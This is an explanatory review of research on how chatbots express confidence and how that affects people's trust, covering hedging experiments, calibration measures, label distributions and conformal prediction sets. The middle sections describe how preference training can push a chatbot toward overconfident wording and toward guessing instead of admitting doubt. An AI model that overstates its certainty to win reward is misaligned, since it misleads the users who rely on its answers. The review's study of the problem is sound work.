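The researchers used bets to measure trust in the AI, but people were betting on their own decisions, so someone who was sure the AI was wrong could still bet the full 10 cents. Lower bets therefore show that people had become less sure how to interpret the AI, not necessarily that they believed it less.

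The "normal" AI was also underconfident by the usual definition. It was right 70% of the time, but its average confidence was about 57%, based on the ranges the researchers used. Participants had good reason to become suspicious of very high confidence, because the AI's normal answers never had more than 85% confidence and any answer above that level was one of the confident mistakes.

The loss of trust also spread to other subjects. When the confident mistakes were all about mathematics or all about trivia, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on that type of question and by 0.5 cents on the other. A user who notices a chatbot's confident mistake about history may trust its arithmetic less, even if that arithmetic is excellent.

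Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction between their results and Vodrahalli and colleagues' finding that exaggerated confidence has benefits, because that study did not examine how trust changes over time. Exaggeration that helps at first could therefore do harm once users start checking the answers.

### Without feedback, people may not learn at all

People often ask an AI about things they don't know, so many never find out whether its answer was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this matters. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, the adviser was always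 right for some participants and always wrong for others.

When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Feedback worked mainly by lowering trust in the unhelpful chatbot. People at first relied heavily on the chatbot's advice, and they relied on it less only when they had evidence that it was wrong.

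Jones and colleagues did not vary how confident the chatbot claimed to be, so their experiments can't show whether people would learn to discount its confidence. Learning this would be harder than what their participants had to learn, because users would also have to remember how sure the chatbot had been each time. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's stated confidence influenced whether people believed its answers, but the accuracy people had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted the answers.

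## Do people prefer chatbot answers that are worded more confidently?

A chatbot usually shows how confident it is through phrases such as "I'm sure" or "I'm not sure, but", or by answering with no sign of doubt. When researchers add doubt to an answer without changing what it recommends, people tend to trust it less and follow it less often. People also rate assertive answers higher, though those answers often differ in other ways.

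### The same medical answers with and without doubt

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. One of these groups saw answers without hedges. In the other two, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The rest of each answer stayed the same.

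| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |
| Correct answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges made a significant difference on all four measures compared with no hedges, while impersonal hedges made no significant difference on any of them. Willingness to use the AI is the measure closest to a preference. People were less willing to use the AI when it used first-person hedges, although they ended up with more correct answers. But each participant saw only one version, so none of them chose between versions.

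The hedges made people more accurate even though they were no more common on wrong answers than on right ones. They probably helped because people were relying on the AI too much. People without the AI searched the web for an estimated 93% of questions and did better than any other group, while those who saw unhedged answers searched for only 19%. If the AI had been right more often, random hedges could easily have made people less accurate.

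It is less clear that wording hedges in the first person matters. In the group that saw impersonal hedges, people agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones. In the group that saw first-person hedges, the figures were 79.5% and 73.4%, a smaller difference that was not significant. The hedges also replaced a direct "Yes" or "No" at the start of the answer, so some people may have disliked the vaguer opening rather than the doubt. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a design advice page that draws on this study, recommends first-person hedges but warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire.

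### What users think chatbots know

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues varied the wording and length of answers separately. Their 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, which are all old models now, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

In the first experiment, participants saw the chatbots' ordinary explanations. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal confidence, calculated from token probabilities, scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but participants' confidence estimates scored only about 0.6, so the explanations had conveyed little of the information in those probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the chatbots'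 accuracy.

The answers in the second experiment came in nine versions, which combined low, medium or high confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. For all three models, people's confidence in the answer rose at each step from "not sure" to "sure". It also rose with the length of the explanation, but longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones (they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

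Readers can therefore take length as a sign of knowledge, and in a study that doesn't control for it, a preference for longer answers could look like a preference for confident ones. Only the versions without an explanation isolated the effect of confident wording, because in the others the chatbot also gave different reasons. For example, in a question about two carts that collide and stick together, the long "not sure" version wrongly suggested that the carts might then move in different directions, so a reader could distrust that answer because of the physics.

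Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, probably because most participants lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted.

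Extra detail can also make people more sceptical. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports an experiment with 210 people who read part of the conversation from a puzzle game and judged whether a player had placed the right piece. They accepted 78.3% of wrong moves when the player's message was generic, 57.1% when it was more detailed and 36.4% when it was hedged. Added detail could therefore account for about half the difference between generic and hedged messages. People can check details about a puzzle piece, whereas Steyvers and colleagues' participants often couldn't judge the explanations they read.

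### A plain answer can sound as certain as "I'm sure"

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people 106 questions about the capitals of little-known countries, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's". Participants decided whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when it expressed certainty or used a plain opening such as "The answer is", and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it expressed doubt.

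Participants saw no answer, so its length or quality could not have influenced them. They seem to have treated doubt as a warning and any other wording as certainty. Human advisers may gain more than chatbots from expressing certainty, since people in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments rated advice higher when it began with "I am very confident". But Zhou and colleagues' sample was small, and reliance was already near 90%, so stronger wording could not have increased it much.

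A chatbot can seem overconfident without claiming to be sure if its plain answers sound certain. Zhou and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 and found that only 5% of their answers expressed certainty or doubt unless the prompt encouraged it. When the models did express certainty, they were wrong 47% of the time.

### An AI's certainty and people's confidence in themselves

An AI's certainty may also affect how sure people are of their own decisions. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to check eight claims with help from an AI, which gave a true-or-false verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Participants could read two documents that the AI had used. They then chose whether to use its verdict or do more research, and rated their confidence in that choice from 1 to 7. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models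 with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints the study.

Participants' confidence averaged about 5.88 when the AI's certainty was above 50% and 5.63 when it was below, a statistically clear but small difference. They also used the AI's verdict more often when its certainty was high (62.6% against 46.5%). However, the high- and low-certainty verdicts were about different claims, so people may have been less confident when the AI's certainty was low because those claims were harder to judge.

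The experiment also tested whether explaining the AI's doubts in words helped. One group read why the AI was or wasn't certain, for example because the two documents conflicted. Another read reasons for the verdict, and a third saw only the verdict and percentage. The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the verdict or how confident they felt. All three groups saw the percentage, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, so they depended less on the chatbot's wording than most users do.

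People may want to know when a chatbot is unsure even if they rate confident answers higher. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), every participant thought it would help to know how confident a chatbot was, and most preferred percentages to labels such as "high" and "low". But they disagreed about what the confidence referred to, and several switched between interpretations during the interview. Preferences may also depend on personality. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) hypothesizes, but does not show, that people with a strong desire for firm answers will prefer a chatbot to hide its uncertainty.

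### How a taste for confidence could enter training

Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers to the same request, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they will choose. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer confident wording and the reward model learns that preference, this training could make the chatbot overconfident.

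#### People compare answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had chatbots write in different styles, including assertive and cautious. Separate groups of people rated the answers' quality, marked their errors and rated their assertiveness. More assertive answers got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68.

That figure makes the evidence that people prefer confidence look stronger than it is. People may see answers as more assertive because the answers are good. Answers in more complex language also got higher ratings (a correlation of 0.53), and people tended to see complex answers as assertive. The instruction to be cautious also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings more than any other fault.

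The annotators' judgments of errors are better evidence. Hosking and colleagues checked some of the answers themselves, leaving out refusals. The paid annotators missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. So raters may reward a confident answer because they believe it is more accurate, even if they don't particularly like its tone.

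Zhou and colleagues also examined human ratings that developers use for training and found that annotators were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. But neither study asked people to choose between confident and unsure versions of the same answer, which would be the most direct test.

#### A reward model learns to predict the choices

A reward model gives each answer a score, R. Developers usually adjust the scores to fit people's choices with this formula:

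P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

Suppose 60% of people prefer "I'm sure it's neutral" to "I think it's neutral". The scores that best fit this preference are higher for the first answer by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the preference is the same on every question, the confident version scores that much higher whether or not "neutral" is right.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour responses that state higher confidence. They made two copies of the same response and added a random confidence score, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, even when people had rejected the response in the original data.

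The two copies had identical text, so this test controls for clarity, length and fluency. But the judges were reward models rather than people, and only a number at the end of each copy expressed confidence. Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models rarely contain such numbers. The models may have learned to favour confident wording and extended that preference to numbers, or they may have treated a 9 as a good mark for the answer.

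#### The chatbot learns to earn high scores

Training can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Developers usually limit how far the chatbot moves from its original behaviour. In the standard version of this method, the best possible result is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(R / β)

where a smaller β allows larger changes. If the chatbot originally used the "sure" and "think" versions equally often and β is 0.1, a difference of 0.41 makes the "sure" version about 58 times as likely as the other. The chatbot would then use it 98% of the time, although only 60% of people preferred it.

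Leng and colleagues compared models before and after training. On one set of questions, the untrained versions gave a wide range of confidence scores, while the trained ones mostly gave high scores. They conclude that ordinary training makes calibration worse, but their detailed results are mixed. Llama3-8B's calibration error fell after training in 9 of 12 comparisons, across six datasets with and without step-by-step reasoning. Most changes for Mistral-7B were small.

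Ordinary training did not require the chatbot to state its confidence, so the reward model had few confidence scores to favour. Leng and colleagues also tried a version of the training that used the same reward model but requested a score in a quarter of the single-question prompts. Llama3-8B's calibration error was then higher than after ordinary training in 9 of the 12 comparisons. On questions about common misconceptions, answered without step-by-step reasoning, the error was 54.8%, compared with 42.5% after ordinary training. This is the best evidence that a reward model's bias can be passed on to the chatbot, though the results for Mistral-7B were again mixed.

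Evidence about tone is weaker. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which had gone through this kind of training, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B in answers that people rated equally good. The two models differed in many other ways, and the researchers call the finding preliminary.

### Training methods that reward justified confidence

Leng and colleagues also tried two corrections. The first retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that people chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. The second leaves the reward model alone and changes how the chatbot's reward is calculated:

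reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward model's score for the answer without its stated confidence, "average" is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 0.5, an answer that scores 1 gets a reward of 1.4 with a stated confidence of 0.9, but only 0.6 with a confidence of 0.1. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.4 with a confidence of 0.9 and 0.4 with a confidence of 0.1. The chatbot therefore gets the most reward by being confident only when its answer is good.

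With this formula, Llama3-8B's calibration error on a set of common-sense questions, answered without step-by-step reasoning, was 4.6%, compared with 17.3% after ordinary training, and its accuracy was about the same. But the formula depends on the reward model's score for an answer rather than on whether the answer is true. If the reward model scores a persuasive mistake highly, the chatbot still gets a higher reward for being confident about it.

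Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. This removes human preferences from the reward, but it doesn't automatically teach a model to express doubt. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get zero reward, guessing is never worse than admitting uncertainty.

Newer models are much more accurate than those in most of these experiments, so their confident answers deserve more trust, but it is still difficult to tell which answers they should hedge. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that most of the leading models it examined rarely decline to answer. It also reviews tests of how well models' confidence separates right from wrong answers to factual questions. Most results fall between 0.70 and 0.85 on the score that Steyvers and colleagues used. In one of the paper's examples,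 a model that is wrong 25% of the time could reduce its errors to 5% only by withholding more than half of its correct answers. A chatbot whose confidence separates answers this poorly would have to express doubt about many correct answers to flag most of its mistakes, and users might then trust those correct answers less.

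## When does the full label distribution help more than the top label and its confidence?

A model's full label distribution should help most when a person doubts the top label and has to choose among the others. If they are already fairly sure of the top label, the other probabilities will rarely change their answer. So probability theory supports the claim by Kural and colleagues that distributions matter to people who are uncertain. The experimental evidence is weaker because, although people often do better with a list of labels or probabilities than with no help, few experiments have compared the full list with the top label alone.

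### When the more confident model is the better guide

Two models that always give the same label are right equally often. The more confident one is a better guide only if its confidence better indicates which answers are right.

Suppose several models give identical labels on a large set of questions and get 72% of them right. The Brier score, or average squared distance between confidence and outcome, can compare their confidence. Lower is better. For a model that reports the same confidence c on every question, the score is

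0.72 × (1 − c)² + 0.28 × c²

| Model's confidence | How often it is right | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0.94 | 72% | 0.250 |
| Always 0.80 | 72% | 0.208 |
| Always 0.72 | 72% | 0.202 |
| 0.95 on half the questions, 0.49 on the rest | 95% and 49% | 0.149 |
| 0.99 on half the questions, 0.75 on the rest | 95% and 49% | 0.183 |

Among the models that always report the same confidence, the calibrated one scores best, and extra confidence makes the score worse. The fourth model is also calibrated but scores much better, because its confidence is higher on the questions it nearly always gets right than on those it gets right about half the time. The last model is overconfident by 15 percentage points on average but still beats the calibrated model that always reports 0.72.

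The score has three parts:

Brier score = a(1 − a) + miscalibration − separation

Here a is the overall accuracy, miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and separation is the variance in accuracy between confidence levels. For the last model, the formula gives 0.202 + 0.035 − 0.053, or about 0.183.

Models A and B can both be calibrated even if A reports 0.95 on the headphones pair and B reports 0.60. B may report 0.60 on a mix of easy and hard pairs that A can tell apart. In that case, A's higher confidence provides real information, which it would not if A were only a sharpened version of B.

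### Combining a person's view with a model's

The other probabilities matter once a person has a view of her own. Under assumptions explained below, she should multiply her probability for each label by the model's, then rescale the three results to add up to one:

combined probability of a label ∝ her probability × the model's probability

Suppose a reader of the headphones pair assigns probabilities of 0.45 to entailment, 0.10 to neutral and 0.45 to contradiction. Multiplying these by model B's probabilities gives 0.45 × 0.35 = 0.158, 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.060 and 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.023. Dividing each product by their sum makes entailment 66% likely, although B's answer was "neutral".

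The table shows the most probable label for three readers. In the last column, the reader sees only "neutral, 60%" and assumes the other two labels are equally likely.

| Reader's own view (entailment, neutral, contradiction) | With A | With B | With C | With "neutral, 60%" only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Torn: 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | Neutral (0.81) | Entailment (0.66) | Contradiction (0.66) | Entailment or contradiction (0.38 each) |
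| Leaning: 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | Neutral (0.93) | Entailment (0.53) | Neutral (0.73) | Neutral (0.56) |
| Sure: 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | Neutral (over 0.99) | Neutral (0.99) | Neutral (0.99) | Neutral (0.99) |

The torn reader thinks neutral is unlikely but has no reason to choose between the other two labels. B's full distribution gives her a reason to choose one of them, and C's gives her a reason to choose the other. If she sees only "neutral, 60%", her best guess has a 38% chance of being right, compared with 66% when she sees the full distribution.

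The leaning reader also needs the full distribution, because she should keep her answer with B and change it with C. She should switch from entailment to neutral when

model's neutral / model's entailment > her entailment / her neutral

Her own ratio is 2. The model's ratio is about 32 for A, 1.7 for B and 12 for C, so she should keep entailment only if the model is B. The top label and its confidence give her only the first number in the model's ratio. If she assumes the remaining probability is split evenly among the other labels, she gets a ratio of 3 and switches, which is wrong if the model is B.

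The reader who is sure keeps the neutral label in every case. She could save time by looking only at the top label, unless the harm from a mistake depends on which label is correct.

### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying the two sets of probabilities is correct if both are calibrated for every label, the labels are equally common (as they nearly are in the Stanford corpus), and the person and the model make independent errors. If some labels are more common than others, she should also divide each product by the label's frequency, because both sets of probabilities already include it and multiplying them counts it twice.

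Independence is harder to defend. It means that among pairs with the same correct label, the model's probabilities don't help predict the person's judgment. But the person and the model read the same sentences, so the same word could mislead both. Suppose each gives neutral 0.60 and splits the rest evenly between the other two labels. Multiplying their probabilities and renormalizing raises neutral to 0.82. If both relied on the same clue, the model has added no evidence and neutral should stay at 0.60.

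Overconfidence can also lead an unsure reader to the wrong label. Suppose B's probabilities are accurate, and a developer sharpens them to about 0.05, 0.95 and 0.00. The answer that looks best to the torn reader changes from entailment to neutral, which now seems 81% likely. Given what she and B know, the real chance that neutral is right is still 25%. The sure reader would answer "neutral" either way, so the exaggeration does her much less harm.

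This multiplication shows how much a distribution could help someone who used it well. Few people will do the multiplication in their heads, so experiments are needed to measure how much the distribution helps in practice.

### When some mistakes cost more than others

The full distribution can also matter to someone who accepts the top label. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who assesses photographs of skin conditions remotely. Even if psoriasis is the most likely diagnosis, she may do better to act as if the patient had melanoma, a skin cancer, because a delay could be so harmful.

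Suppose two models both report "psoriasis, 60%". One gives melanoma 0.35 and eczema 0.05, and the other reverses those numbers. If missing a melanoma is ten times as costly as an unnecessary referral to a specialist, the expected costs are:

| Decision | Melanoma 0.35 | Melanoma 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refer the patient | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Don't refer | 3.50 | 0.50 |

The doctor should refer the first patient but not the second, even though the top label and confidence are the same for both. The numbers are invented, and missing a melanoma may be far more than ten times as harmful as an unnecessary referral. If it were fifty times as harmful, she should refer both patients.

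Hullman and colleagues point out that accuracy is a poor measure of decisions like this. A doctor who refers a patient with a 35% chance of melanoma will usually find that the patient doesn't have it, but the referral was still the right choice. Most of the experiments below count only correct labels, so they can't show whether the full distribution helps people make better decisions of this kind.

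### Doctors who saw seven probabilities

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) had 302 people diagnose skin lesions from photographs. Most were dermatologists or training to become dermatologists. Participants chose from seven diagnoses, three malignant and four benign. They first diagnosed each image alone, then saw one of four kinds of help and answered again.

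Raters' accuracy in diagnosing lesions rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw an image-recognition AI's probabilities for all seven diagnoses. Probabilities based on the answers of 511 earlier human raters also helped. The AI's overall probability that the lesion was malignant did not help, and neither did similar images with known diagnoses. A probability of malignancy is useful for deciding whether to take a tissue sample, but it can't distinguish one benign diagnosis from another.

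This result doesn't show that people need all seven probabilities, because no group saw only the AI's top diagnosis. Each batch of images contained equal numbers of the seven diagnoses, and the AI recognized 77.7% of cases, averaged across the diagnoses. Someone who always copied its top diagnosis would therefore have done about as well as the participants did with the full list.

The way participants changed their answers is better evidence that the other probabilities mattered. When participants changed their diagnosis, they nearly always switched to the AI's top one. Those who kept a different diagnosis had usually chosen one the AI ranked second or third. Participants were also more likely to change when the AI gave their own diagnosis a much lower probability than its top one. This roughly matches the switching rule. But Tschandl and colleagues did not vary the probabilities at random,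 so participants may have kept some second-ranked diagnoses because the lesion itself looked ambiguous.

#### Less experienced and less confident doctors gained more

The least experienced participants changed 26.0% of their diagnoses, compared with 14.7% for the experts. Among experts, the help raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when they were unsure of their first answer and made no significant difference when they were confident (−0.7 points). There were only 15 experts, and the researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people answered, so these figures are rough.

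Later research on AI help for skin-cancer diagnosis also found that less experienced doctors benefit more. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a 2024 analysis of 12 studies, with 67,700 diagnostic evaluations, in which doctors who weren't dermatologists gained the most.

Showing the full distribution did not protect participants from a faulty AI. In a second experiment with 155 participants, the researchers rearranged some of the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest probability. A typical gain of 9.5 percentage points became a loss of 6.3, and participants at every level of experience did worse.

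Participants took an average of only 4.6 seconds to answer again after seeing the seven probabilities, compared with 5.2 seconds for the single probability of malignancy and 16.5 seconds for the similar images.

### Full probabilities compared with the top answer alone

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* includes two experiments with the comparison that the skin-cancer study lacked. In both, some participants saw only an AI's answer, and others also saw its probability for every option. The AI was right on six questions out of ten.

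One experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5. Each of the four groups had 20 people:

| What participants saw | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and all probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
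| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the probabilities followed the AI less often when it was right and corrected it more often when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, and the groups were so small that either could be due to chance. The probabilities, which ChatGPT-5 wrote itself, were also poor. It often gave a wrong answer a very high probability, which left almost none for the alternatives.

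The AI's explanations helped far more. The researchers had asked for a sentence or two about each option, which may have conveyed the case for and against the alternatives better than percentages did. But in the second experiment, which used visual puzzles with eight options, explanations were no better than the other kinds of help.

People working alone solved 24.6% of those puzzles, and the groups with AI help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that saw all eight probabilities did best, but its lead over the other groups with AI help was not statistically significant. The researchers chose the ten puzzles separately for each group, so some groups may have had harder ones.

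Participants seem to have missed some of the information in those probabilities. The researchers tested a simple rule on the same group's answers. It accepts the AI's answer if that answer's probability is more than 10 percentage points above the second-highest one, and otherwise keeps the participant's answer. The rule scored 69.5%, while the participants scored 60.5%. It accepted the AI's answer on 95.0% of the puzzles the AI got right, while participants did so on 75.8%. The rule uses the second-highest probability as well as the AI's confidence in its top answer. The test covered only ten puzzles, so the rule's advantage may not carry over to others.

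The probabilities did not clearly improve people's answers, but people liked them, at least for the puzzles. They rated the probabilities 4.42 out of 5 for clarity, compared with 3.50 for the explanations and 3.43 for a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI.

### A short list instead of probabilities

Another way to show alternatives is a prediction set, a list of plausible labels that gets longer when the model is less sure. A method called conformal prediction adjusts the length so that the list contains the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 95%.

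For natural language inference, a developer could take 99 labeled sentence pairs that the model did not see in training. For each pair, she subtracts the model's probability for the correct label from 1, so a higher score means the model did worse. She uses the 95th smallest score as a cut-off. For a new pair, she lists every label for which 1 minus the model's probability is no higher than the cut-off.

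This works because a new pair from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the sorted results. It therefore has a 95% chance of falling at or below the cut-off, in which case its correct label is on the list.

If the cut-off is 0.80, the list includes every label with a probability of at least 0.20. Model A's list is "neutral", B's is "entailment, neutral" and C's is "neutral, contradiction". The lists distinguish B from C, but they don't show how much more likely one listed label is than another, so they are less useful when some mistakes are worse than others.

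#### Lists helped people most when they had one label

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), 450 people tried to identify objects in briefly shown photographs, emotions in Reddit comments, or the type of thing a name referred to. Some worked alone, some saw the model's top three labels, and others saw a conformal list. The two kinds of list contained the correct label about equally often, and neither ranked the labels or showed probabilities.

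In all three tasks, people were more accurate with the conformal lists than with the fixed lists of three labels. On the emotions task, they got 59.1% right with conformal lists and 55.4% with fixed lists. The conformal lists helped most when they contained only one label. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from showing people when the model was confident, which a top label with a good confidence score could also do.

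The three-label lists significantly improved people's accuracy over working alone in two of the three tasks, even though the lists gave no sign of the model's confidence. But the experiment had no group that saw the top label with its confidence, so it can't show whether the extra labels add anything to that information.

People with the model's lists did not beat the model on every task. On the emotion task, the model's top label was right 67.2% of the time, while people with its lists were right 59.1% of the time. People with conformal lists beat the model at identifying objects, but they tended to do worse with the lists than without them on objects the model recognized poorly, such as batteries and cellphones.

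#### Long lists for distorted images

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) tested a harder task, with 1,000 possible labels. Each of the 600 participants labelled 16 images, seeing either no AI prediction, the top label and its probability, the top ten labels with their probabilities, or a conformal prediction set. Twelve of the images were severely distorted, for example by blur or artificial snow, which made the AI much less accurate.

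On ordinary images, people did no better with the conformal lists than with the other AI displays, and sometimes did worse. On distorted images, the lists had some advantage, especially when they were short. The table shows why they could help on the hardest distorted images:

| Hard distorted images | Top label correct | Correct label in top ten | Correct label on conformal list | Average length of list |
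| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With shorter lists | 0% | 60% | 90% | 30 labels |
| With longer lists | 10% | 20% | 90% | 91 labels |

A confident top label was nearly useless here, and even a list of ten labels often left out the correct one. People could benefit from the conformal list, but only by searching through dozens of labels.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants took slightly longer with the ten labels or the conformal list than with one label or no AI. They said they would pay similar amounts to use any of the three AI displays again, and if anything they undervalued the conformal lists. In Cresswell and colleagues' study, conformal lists made people significantly faster at classifying names but not at the other two tasks.

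#### What 95% doesn't guarantee

Hullman and colleagues explain that the 95% in a conformal list is an average over many cases. It is easy to misread as the chance that a particular list contains the correct label. Suppose five-sixths of the cases are easy and their lists contain the correct label 99% of the time, while the lists for the hard cases contain it only 75% of the time. The average is still 95%, but a person who needs help with a hard case would be relying on a much less reliable list.

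The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the ones the developer used to set the cut-off. Distorted images break that condition, so the guarantee does not cover them, though the lists in Zhang and colleagues' experiment still worked well on them.

### When a calibrated AI is still hard to use

People can find it hard to combine even a perfectly calibrated AI's confidence with their own judgement. *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested this with a card game. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. They rated their confidence that it was red, saw the AI's confidence, and could then change their guess. They played 24 rounds and earned £0.12 for each point.

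With two possible answers, a confidence of 60% in red leaves 40% for black, so the game can't test whether showing extra labels helps. It does test whether people can combine an AI's probability with their own, which they also need to do with three labels.

The researchers controlled which cards people saw. Suppose the AI reports 60% red for each of two piles, one 70% red and the other 50% red. The AI is calibrated because the piles average 60% red. In one group, the visible cards made the 70% pile look mostly black and the 50% pile look mostly red. Once these participants knew the AI's number, their own impression misled them about which pile was redder.

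The AI and a person are *aligned*, in the researchers' sense, if red never becomes less likely when both are more confident of it. They don't need to report similar numbers. The researchers measured the largest violation:

alignment error = largest value of P(red | a, h) − P(red | a′, h′), where a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′

Here a and a′ are two levels of the AI's confidence in red, and h and h′ are two levels of the person's confidence in red. The error was 0.20 in the group that saw the misleading cards, 0.06 in a group that saw an ordinary random sample, and 0.10 in a group whose cards exaggerated the differences between piles.

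When their first guess was not the best one, participants in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the misaligned group. When their first guess was already the best one, they kept it 1 or 2 points less often. The groups saw different cards, so the AI's alignment may not explain the whole difference.

A fourth group provides a cleaner test because it saw the same kind of misleading cards as the misaligned group, but with the AI's confidence adjusted. The researchers sorted earlier rounds by the participant's confidence and the AI's original report, then calculated the average share of red cards in each category, which the adjusted AI reported. In effect, the adjusted AI had already combined the two opinions without assuming that their errors were independent.

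This adjustment reduced the alignment error to 0.12 but improved people's final guesses by only about 2 percentage points. The evidence for an improvement was strong when the first guess had been the best one and weak otherwise. The adjustment also requires a measure of the user's confidence, which most systems don't collect.

The study recruited 703 people, but 302 of them only supplied the data for the adjustment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez divided the other 401 among the four groups and excluded 61 for unusual answers to simple test rounds, so the comparisons involve 340 people.

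#### Alignment could make an AI easier to learn

A follow-up paper, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026), studied how quickly someone could learn when to follow an AI. The card game had four levels of human confidence and 13 levels of AI confidence. Without alignment, a player might have to learn the best guess for each of the 52 combinations. With perfect alignment, she only needs to learn one cut-off for each of her four confidence levels, guessing red if the AI's confidence is above the cut-off and black if it isn't.

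The researchers measured the cost of learning by regret, the expected number of points a player loses compared with someone who knew the best strategy from the start. If H is the number of human confidence levels, B the number of AI confidence levels and T the number of rounds, then

without alignment, worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √(H × B × T)

with perfect alignment, regret can grow no faster than √(H × T × log T)

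The second formula doesn't contain B, so an aligned AI can report its confidence in finer steps without becoming harder to learn.

The researchers then ran learning programs on existing data from the card game and from four tasks in Vodrahalli and colleagues' research. Although alignment was imperfect in all of them, programs that looked for cut-offs still lost fewer points than one that learned every combination separately. The exception was predicting people's incomes, where a positive answer did not reliably become more likely as the AI's confidence in it rose. The researchers tested no new participants, and the programs kept a complete record of every earlier round, so the results show how much easier the learning problem becomes, but not how quickly people would solve it.

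## Do people trust models whose uncertainty resembles their own?

People seem to trust an AI more when it makes the same mistakes they do. The evidence that they also trust it more when its uncertainty resembles their own is much weaker. It comes from the second half of the study by Kural and colleagues, in which each participant rated only the model whose probabilities were closest to their own choices.

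### Measuring how far apart two distributions are

The usual measures are based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P is a person's label distribution and Q is a model's, then

forward divergence = D(P‖Q) = sum over labels of P × log(P / Q)

inverse divergence = D(Q‖P) = sum over labels of Q × log(Q / P)

Both divergences are zero when the distributions are identical. The forward divergence weights each label by the person's probability, so it is large when the model assigns almost no probability to a label that the person gives substantial probability. The inverse divergence weights each label by the model's probability, so it is large in the reverse case.

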